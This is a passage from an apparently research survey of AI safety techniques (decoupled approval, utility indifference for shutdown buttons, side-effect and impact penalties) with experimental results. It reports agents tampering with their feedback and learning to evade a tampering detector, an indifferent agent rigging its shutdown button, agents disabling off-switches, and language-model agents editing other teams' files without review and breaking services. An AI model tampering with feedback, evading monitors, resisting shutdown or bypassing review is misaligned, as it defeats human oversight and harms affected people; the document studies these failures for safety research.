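Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the overseer about the other, $k$. Training then uses the feedback only to make $k$ more or less likely. Suppose the true approval is $\delta(s,k)$ and the corruption adds an amount $c$, which depends on what $a$ did to the world. The average update is

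$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that makes $k$ more likely. The last term factors into two expectations because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The final factor is zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1, so the corruption has no effect on the average update.

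This is a policy baseline in which the agent's own policy supplies the default, as in Taylor's rule. If corruption adds the same amount regardless of the query, every query receives the same expected corruption, so the reduction is exact for a single step. The usual convergence guarantees may not cover a default that changes with the policy, but Uesato and colleagues prove convergence separately for their Q-learning version, in which the agent learns a value for each action.

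The assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise feedback specifically on queries about those same actions. For example, an agent might persuade its overseer that persuasion is good. If the agent sometimes does this, queries about persuasion score higher, so training makes persuasion more common, which raises those scores further. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the method might still work if such actions are rare enough, but do not prove it.

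The experiment used a three-dimensional environment where an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The distance between two blocks encoded the feedback, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
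|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the agent disturbs the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval for single actions, which gave the agent no reason to look for the blocks. It still tampered when it came across them on the way to the apples, and decoupling reduced this.

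The penalty relied on a neural network trained to detect tampering. The network worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had learned to move each block a little at a time and evaded detection in 46% of episodes.

Each figure is the average of two training runs of the same method. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for agents trained on ordinary reward, whose rates differed by 20 points. The approval came from a network trained beforehand on the true rewards, so the experiment does not test whether people could judge actions that the agent never takes.

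### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting an AI's utility so that it expects to do equally well whether or not a chosen event happens. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action $a$, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. With $U_N$ as the normal utility and $U_S$ as a utility that rewards shutting down, the combined utility is

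$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if unpressed} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if pressed} \end{cases} \qquad f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{unpressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

If someone presses the button, the term $f(a)$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility is therefore $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{unpressed}; a]$ whether or not the button is pressed. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts as though nobody will. If someone presses it, the agent shuts down, because $f(a)$ does not depend on its second action.

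This differs from substitution because the button still affects utility, but the compensating reward makes the two outcomes equal on average. The timing of that reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version in which the agent receives only what it would expect once it has reached the button, and finds that the agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids the button.

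The two operations can produce similar behaviour. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward by serving drinks to people wearing them. With no remedy, it gives everyone a wristband. One remedy substitutes a different event for wearing a wristband, so that the reward for a drink depends on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. Another gives the robot a correction when it moves from the door to the bar, cancelling whatever it gained by handing out extra wristbands. With either remedy, the robot gives wristbands only to people who seem old enough. But if a child gets one by mistake, the robot with the correction will serve them, while the robot with the substituted event will serve them only if it believes they are an adult.

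The difference is larger when the agent can make the button press depend on a chance outcome that affects its utility. The payment formula conditions on the button staying unpressed, so, unlike substitution, it allows the lottery exploit from the previous section. In Soares and colleagues' version, $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails raises $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{unpressed}]$ to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

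*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) cites earlier results that indifference methods remove the agent's incentive to control the shutdown instruction. The coin example is an exception for this formula. Without the arm, the button would have stayed unpressed and the agent's expected utility would have been 5 instead of 10, so the agent does have an incentive to control the button. Armstrong's original proposal recommended using something like a quantum measurement as the event because its probability stays constant, which isn't guaranteed for a person's decision to press a button.

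Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to prepare for shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and a feature that stops the machines on shutdown would lower $U_N$ from 50 to 49. If someone presses the button, $U_S$ is 0 if the machines stop and −100 if they don't. A path-specific agent whose default forecast gives a 10% chance of a press scores including the feature at 44.1 and omitting it at 35, so it includes the feature. The indifferent agent scores these options at 49 and 50, because the utility added after a press offsets the whole loss of 100. Soares and colleagues prove that the indifferent agent would not accept any reduction in $U_N$ to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

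Carey and Everitt therefore distinguish utility indifference from *causal indifference*, their name for the approach in Taylor's rule. Unlike utility indifference, causal indifference gives an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Neither gives the agent a reason to make sure that the person deciding whether to press the button is properly informed.

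## Side effect penalties and impact measures

Side effect penalties are meant to protect everything the designers did not think to name, whereas substitution and utility indifference require designers to name what they want to protect, such as a reward program or a shutdown button. To build a side effect penalty, designers choose a baseline, a measure of how far the world has moved from it, and a weight for the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues that a poor baseline and a poor measure lead to different kinds of bad behaviour.

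The penalty is weighted against the reward because a useful agent has to change something. If a vase stands on a robot's shortest path, going round it takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty protects the vase. But a robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop the robot from making the omelette at all.

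### The baseline

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It needs no calculation, but every later change counts as a deviation, even the movement of a clock's hands, which can give the agent a reason to interfere with what other people are doing.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. A penalty measured against this baseline doesn't count changes that would have happened anyway, but it can lead to offsetting, where the agent collects its reward and then undoes the good it did.

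*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's current state. The penalty therefore counts each change once, when the agent makes it.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

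The stepwise baseline also misses some side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a closed door and an intact vase, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

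The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, whereas the 2018 paper favoured the stepwise one. But the later experiments didn't test for offsetting, so they don't show which baseline is better overall.

Doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a driving agent with the stepwise baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that such an agent might take its hands off the wheel because that seems the least disruptive choice. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would then need a suitable default for every task, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

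### Low impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had very powerful systems in mind. They give the AI the utility

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is its task, $R$ its impact and $\mu$ the weight. The task utility has an upper bound and the impact does not, so success at the task can never pay for unlimited impact.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggest sending the "on" signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. An AI is low-impact if the world given $X$ looks much like the world given $\neg X$.

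Low impact is hard to define because any action changes the position of countless particles, and some small changes grow. Suppose an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this tips a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein think this should still count as low impact, since nobody could have predicted it. They therefore compare probabilities before the action instead of outcomes after it.

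One of their measures describes the world with billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. With $V_w$ as the list of values these variables take in world $w$, the impact is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing many of these variables. But the formula as written could miss a very large change, because with billions of variables, every exact combination of values has a tiny probability. An AI could move the world to an entirely different set of combinations, and no single probability would change much as long as the outcome remained spread over enough of them. Adding up the differences in probability over all combinations would catch this.

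Another measure is how much the expected value of each utility function in a large set depends on whether the AI is on. A third is how much evidence an ideal reasoner would need, decades later, to tell whether the AI had ever run. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace had a very low impact by that standard.

Armstrong and Levinstein did not implement any of these measures. Later researchers simplified the problem by studying agents in small worlds with a known list of states and actions. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review of the area, describes even the definition of low impact as an open problem.

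### Relative reachability

In a small world, one can measure deviation by how hard it is to get back. Let $N$ be the number of steps an agent needs to get from state $x$ to state $y$. The reachability of $y$ from $x$, under the agent's best policy, is

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0.

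An obvious penalty is $1 - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of returning from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline $s'_t$. But once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the baseline and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds no further penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead look at all $n$ states of the world and average how much harder each state $z$ has become to reach:

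$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{z} \big[\,\mathrm{Reach}(s'_t; z) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t; z)\,\big]_+$$

The subscript $+$ means that a negative difference counts as 0. This penalty is called *relative reachability*. In one of their tests, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either down into a corner, where the box will be stuck for good, or to the right. It can't restore the exact starting position in either case, because after pushing the box back from the right it would be standing on the wrong side. The simple penalty is therefore the same for both, and the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is larger for the corner, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is anywhere else, so with this penalty it pushes the box to the right.

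Computing the sum requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which is impractical beyond small grids. The sum also weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would bring back some of the specification work.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward of kind $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ and then pursued only $R_i$. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, *attainable utility preservation* uses

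$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right| \qquad \text{scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

$$\text{total} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}$$

The designers don't know the correct reward function, or they would have used it. But an agent that breaks expensive equipment becomes less able to achieve many possible goals, probably including the ones the designers care about.

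In an invented example, a robot can deliver a box by rolling through a vase or by going around it. One auxiliary reward is for putting flowers in the vase and the other is for being near a window. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action. The scale is $8 + 2 = 10$.

| Action | Task reward | $Q$ for flowers | $Q$ for window | Penalty | Total with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
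| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| Go round the vase | 0.8 | 7 | 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

Without the penalty, the robot breaks the vase. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it goes round.

Both routes happen to bring the robot closer to the window, and it is penalised for that improvement too. Relative reachability would have ignored the improvement. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because of shutdown. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could become better at almost every auxiliary goal by preventing this, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder changes people want.

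The attainable utility measure reduces to relative reachability if each state has one auxiliary reward that the agent can collect only in that state and only once, and if the penalty applies only to losses.

In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough, so the rewards don't have to involve vases. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that protects the right thing.

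### Penalties based on future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason why side effects matter: someone may want the agent to do another job in the same place afterwards. It represents that job as reaching a randomly chosen goal state $i$, with probability $F(i)$, and adds a reward for being able to do it:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

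Here $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to goal $i$, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula becomes a reward for reversibility.

An agent with this reward would also try to stop other people from making future tasks harder. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. The term $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$ becomes

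$$\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state. Suppose the reference agent is 3 steps from the goal. If the real agent has left itself 5 steps away, it gets $\gamma^5$ and has lost something. If it has arranged matters so that it is 1 step away, it gets $\gamma^3$, the same as if it had done nothing.

In a world without randomness, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, in this case, an agent with no task of its own can do no better than follow the baseline policy. The derivation therefore justifies relative reachability, which the 2018 paper had supported only by intuition. The 2020 paper takes the baseline policy as given and doesn't explain how to choose it.

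### Tests in grid worlds

Turner and colleagues compared several combinations of baseline and measure in five small grid worlds. An agent could fail by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes penalised | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
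| No penalty | none | none | crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | none |
| Attainable utility | starting state | gains and losses | off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility | inaction | gains and losses | vase |
| Attainable utility | stepwise inaction | losses | off-switch |
| Relative reachability | inaction | losses | off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, so the table is better evidence about the choice of baseline and penalty than about the two measures.

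The penalised agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. Its penalty for disabling the switch at the first step was small because the penalty compared that action with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. For an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, this comparison gives a difference of 1. Comparing with an actual shutdown would have given 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996.

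Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in a puzzle where an agent collects coins and boxes block the way. With two boxes, an agent without a penalty caused 2 side effects per episode. An agent rewarded for reversibility caused just as many, because collecting a coin was already irreversible. The future-task agent caused none when the researchers computed its reward exactly. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without a penalty.

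### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test agents in worlds too complicated to list state by state. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, and many are so fragile that a careless agent destroys them. The side effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that agents should not be trained on this score, since penalising damage to green cells directly would defeat the purpose of the test.

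*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

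| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as many |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |

A cruder penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state protected green cells better in two of the tasks without random changes. This is unsurprising, since in a static world this penalty is nearly the same as the side effect score. In the task with random new cells, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

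These results were more encouraging than one might expect from a single, almost arbitrary auxiliary reward, but the agents in the table were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. In separate runs, agents tended to cause more side effects as the number of training levels grew, although penalised agents still caused fewer than unpenalised ones.

### The cost of a large weight

Every penalised agent stops doing its task if the penalty weight is high enough. In the vase example, the robot does nothing at any $\lambda$ above 4. In the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the limit was 1, because reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so reaching the goal was worth $1 - \lambda$. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

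Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a large penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure earlier and thought it unsafe, because a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

A small change to the vase example shows how this can happen. Suppose going round earns 0.1 instead of 0.8. The robot then breaks the vase at any $\lambda$ below about 1.11 and does nothing at any $\lambda$ above that, so no weight makes it go round. Lowering the weight is therefore safe only if there is a careful way of doing the task that is worth nearly as much to the agent as the careless one, and designers may not know whether there is.

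There may be no safe penalty weight for a powerful AI. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news that the AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy or later AI research, so every useful action would have a large impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes allowing specific kinds of impact. In one scheme, two AIs help aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each calculates its impact as though the other were switched off. Under that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so supplying the right coordinate counts as having almost no impact. Together, the two coordinates let the laser deflect the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other. A simpler scheme exempts the AI's written answer from the penalty, but then nothing protects people from a harmful answer.

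### Penalties on language model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models, for which nobody can compute the values $Q_i$. They replace each auxiliary value with a score $q_i$ from an overseer, which can be a smaller language model. The penalty for action $a$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

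where $a_0$ is a cautious default action, and the agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is.

They also adjust the weight during use. After each action the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of violations the designers will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight stays level when there are nine clean steps for each violation, which is a rate of 10%.

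The method relies on the tendency of heavily penalised agents to do nothing. If every action except the default has some penalty, a large enough penalty weight makes the agent always choose the default, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. They can therefore prove that the long-run rate of violations will not exceed the target. This limits only the average rate, and they say the method is poorly suited to cases where a single violation would be catastrophic.

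They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical actions such as stealing and betrayal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each available action, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each assessing one ethical concern. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
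| Always take the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, violations fell by about two fifths with no loss of reward. But the penalty relied on a count of violations for every option, which designers of a general impact penalty would not have. These games have no "do nothing" action, so the default was whichever action had the fewest violations, according to separate calls to Sonnet. The penalty also uses an absolute value, as attainable utility preservation does, so it penalizes an action that the overseers consider better than the default as much as one they consider worse by the same amount.

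Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tried a penalty on agents that share a code repository. Each agent owns some files and needs a reviewer's approval for changes to anyone else's. When the reviewer is unavailable, an agent will often help a colleague by editing its own files without review, which the paper calls a favour. In the tasks used to test the penalty, the most obvious favour broke a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed.

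The penalty was a statement in the prompt that the agents would earn 10 points for each test their own work passed and lose 10 for each failed test of the absent teams' services. Before each task, the agents also saw a record of the points they had lost so far. Both agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with no further training.

With the penalty, the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the share of favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Out of 200 tasks, the number with a favour fell from 155 to 141, and the number of harmful favours fell from 68 to 34. The table also includes two conditions in which agents received a report on the failed tests and lost no points.

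| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report of failed tests and the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also identified the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, harmful favours halved and safe ones became more common. In one task, an agent without the penalty changed a shared function so that it produced ten-character codes for everyone. With the penalty, the agent added an optional length setting and kept the usual eight characters for other users. Some of the familiar paralysis also appeared. In another task, an agent without the penalty made a harmless change to a file. With the penalty, it approved the same proposal but didn't edit the file, while its colleague kept asking the absent reviewer.

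The reports reduced harm about as much as the penalty did and left the agents more willing to help. The penalty record also told agents that they had broken something, so much of the penalty's effect may have come from that information rather than from the lost points. The penalty covered only damage that the absent teams' tests could detect, whereas relative reachability and attainable utility preservation try to protect things for which nobody has written a test.

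## No reason to change something versus a reason not to change it

To compare an impact penalty with a path-specific objective, suppose that the penalty covers only the delicate part of the world, $Z$, and not the whole state. Both methods then need the same forecast, the course $Z_{\bar a}$ that $Z$ would take under a default action $\bar a$. But they do different things with it:

$$\text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}] \qquad\qquad \text{penalised: } \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_a} - \lambda\, d(Z_a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

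Here $d$ is a distance and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Unlike the path-specific agent, the penalised agent calculates its reward from the course $Z$ will actually follow, then subtracts a penalty for the distance between that course and the default one.

It helps to isolate what an agent gains by changing $Z$:

$$G(a) = U_{a,\,Z_a} - U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}$$

An ordinary agent's score is $U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} + G(a)$. The path-specific objective leaves out $G(a)$, however large it is. The penalized objective keeps $G(a)$ and subtracts a penalty, so the agent will still accept the penalty if the gain is big enough. In the barging task, the agent earns 10 by pushing the person and taking the short way, and all of it comes from moving the person. If having the person in the river counts as a distance of 1, $\lambda$ has to be above 9 to prevent the push. If the ice cream were worth 1,000,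 $\lambda$ would have to be above 999. The path-specific agent scores the plan at 0 in both cases.

Designers also have to specify the distance $d$, which the path-specific objective doesn't need. For a person's political beliefs, designers would have to decide how far apart any two sets of beliefs are, which may be nearly as hard as ranking them.

### What each method does to the diagram

The table shows how $Z$ enters each objective. All three also have an arrow straight from the action to the reward.

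| Objective | Paths through $Z$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | action → $Z$ → reward |
| Path-specific | default action → $Z$ → reward |
| Penalised | action → $Z$ → reward, and action → $Z$ → penalty |

The path-specific objective disconnects $Z$ from the agent's action. The penalty leaves the original path in place and adds another.

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) diagrams a recommender system with a penalty that depends on users' actual opinions and on a baseline, the opinions they would have had after seeing inert posts, which change nobody's mind. Carey points out that the penalty gives the system a control incentive over users' opinions, because it will now try to keep them close to the baseline.

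The same is true in the barging task. With a weight of 11, the penalised agent takes the long way and scores 1. If the person had instead been where a push would have put them, the agent would have scored −10. Because the scores differ, the agent has a control incentive over the person's position under the definition Carey and colleagues gave in 2020. That definition covers a reason to keep the person out of the water as well as a reason to push them in. The path-specific agent would have scored 1 either way.

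So a penalty doesn't remove a path. Where an agent had no control incentive to begin with, a penalty can create one.

### Impact incentives

Designers add a penalty to reduce an agent's influence on $Z$, whether or not the agent profits from that influence. Control incentives don't capture this aim, so Carey defines an *impact incentive*. Choose a baseline policy $\bar\pi$, a distance $\delta$ and a threshold $c > 0$. The agent has an impact incentive on $Z$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, there is some setting $\varepsilon$ of the chance factors in the world for which

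$$\delta\big(Z^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, Z^{\bar\pi}(\varepsilon)\big) > c$$

In other words, every optimal way of doing the task can move $Z$ more than $c$ away from where the baseline policy would have left it. The agent may gain nothing from the change, so "incentive" has a looser meaning here than in "control incentive".

The graphical test is looser too. A control incentive requires a chain, and an impact incentive requires only a fork:

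$$\text{control: } \text{action} \rightarrow Z \rightarrow \text{utility} \qquad\qquad \text{impact: } Z \leftarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

If no path leads from the action to $Z$, then $Z$ is the same under every policy. If no path leads from the action to the utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline policy, which has no impact. When both paths exist, an impact incentive is possible. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, and $Z$ and the utility both equal its choice. The agent chooses 1 because that gives higher utility, which also sets $Z$ to 1. A baseline policy that chooses 0 would have left $Z$ at 0, so the agent changes $Z$ even though $Z$ has no effect on utility.

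A penalty limits this kind of influence. Carey notes that an agent maximising a penalised objective has the smallest impact, as measured by the chosen distance, for the level of expected task utility it achieves. A policy with the same utility and less impact would score higher, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

| Objective | Control incentive over $Z$ | Impact incentive on $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
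| Path-specific | removed | can remain |
| Penalised | kept or created | limited, depending on the weight |

Whether an effect counts as a means or a by-product can depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a program that learns to predict each action's reward and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the utility in the diagram is the reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from the action to the utility, and the program can have a control incentive over it. If the utility is the prediction, the next state is not on that path, and only an impact incentive is possible. The program behaves identically in both cases, and any harm it does to the next state may be just as finely tuned to its goal. Finding no control incentive in one diagram is therefore weak reassurance if another reasonable diagram of the same system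 has one.

### Two variants of the barging task

Two variants of the barging task, constructed for this comparison, distinguish the methods by the agent's behavior. In both, the short way is closed, the long way still gives a reward of 1, and having the person in the river instead of on the path counts as a distance of 1.

In the first variant, a middle route gives a reward of 2, but it is so narrow that an agent taking it will knock the person into the river. The fall itself adds nothing to the agent's reward. The default is to wait, which leaves the person on the path.

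The path-specific agent scores the middle way at 2 and takes it. Pretending that the person will stay on the path makes no difference, because their position never affected the reward. The penalised agent scores the middle way at $2 - \lambda$ and refuses it if $\lambda$ is above 1. The agent that deleted another team's file from a shared cache was in a similar situation.

In the second variant, the person has decided to go for a swim. The agent can leave them alone and earn 1, or hold them back, arrive slightly later and earn 0.9.

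| Objective | Let the person swim | Hold them back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.9 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 0.9 |
| Penalty, starting-state baseline | $1 - \lambda$ | 0.9 |
| Penalty, inaction baseline | 1 | $0.9 - \lambda$ |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent holds the person back at any weight above 0.1, so any weight that protects the person in the first variant also holds them back in the second.

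Farquhar and colleagues distinguish their path-specific agent from one that tries not to influence the delicate state and from one that tries to keep it constant. The second variant shows how the last two differ. The starting-state penalty rewards keeping the person where they are, whereas the inaction penalty rewards leaving the outcome as it would have been without the agent. The path-specific agent is rewarded for neither, and it lets the person swim because holding them back wastes time.

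A poor forecast also does less harm under the path-specific objective than under a penalty. If designers fix the person's position at "path", the agent is wrong about where the person will be, but it still lets them swim. If the short way had been open, the agent would have lost some reward, because it would have taken the long way for 1 when it could have waited for the path to clear and earned 10. With a penalty, the agent acts to make the same wrong forecast true.

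One could also combine the methods by scoring reward with the default course of $Z$ and still charging for actual changes:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - \lambda\, d(Z_a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

In the original task, pushing the person and taking the short way then scores $-\lambda$, so the agent takes the long way at any weight. In the first variant, it avoids the middle way at any weight above 1. A weight of 1.1 is therefore enough for both tasks, whereas the penalty alone needed a weight above 9. But the control incentive returns, and with a starting-state baseline this agent would also hold the swimmer back.

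### Interference and offsetting

Holding the swimmer back is an example of *interference*, also known as clinginess, in which a penalised agent prevents changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues tested for it in a grid world based on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can reach it in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

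On a scale where 1 meant reaching the goal without interfering and 0 meant removing the dish, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0, so the penalty made them perform worse than the agent without one.

A cruder penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the starting state, did not cause interference. In this world no action could restore the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did and gave it no reason to touch the dish.

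*Offsetting* has a similar cause. In another grid world, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase stands safely on the floor. Once it has collected the reward, it can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

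The table gives the results for relative reachability when reachability falls with the number of steps needed.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | removes the dish | leaves the vase safe |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | leaves the vase safe |

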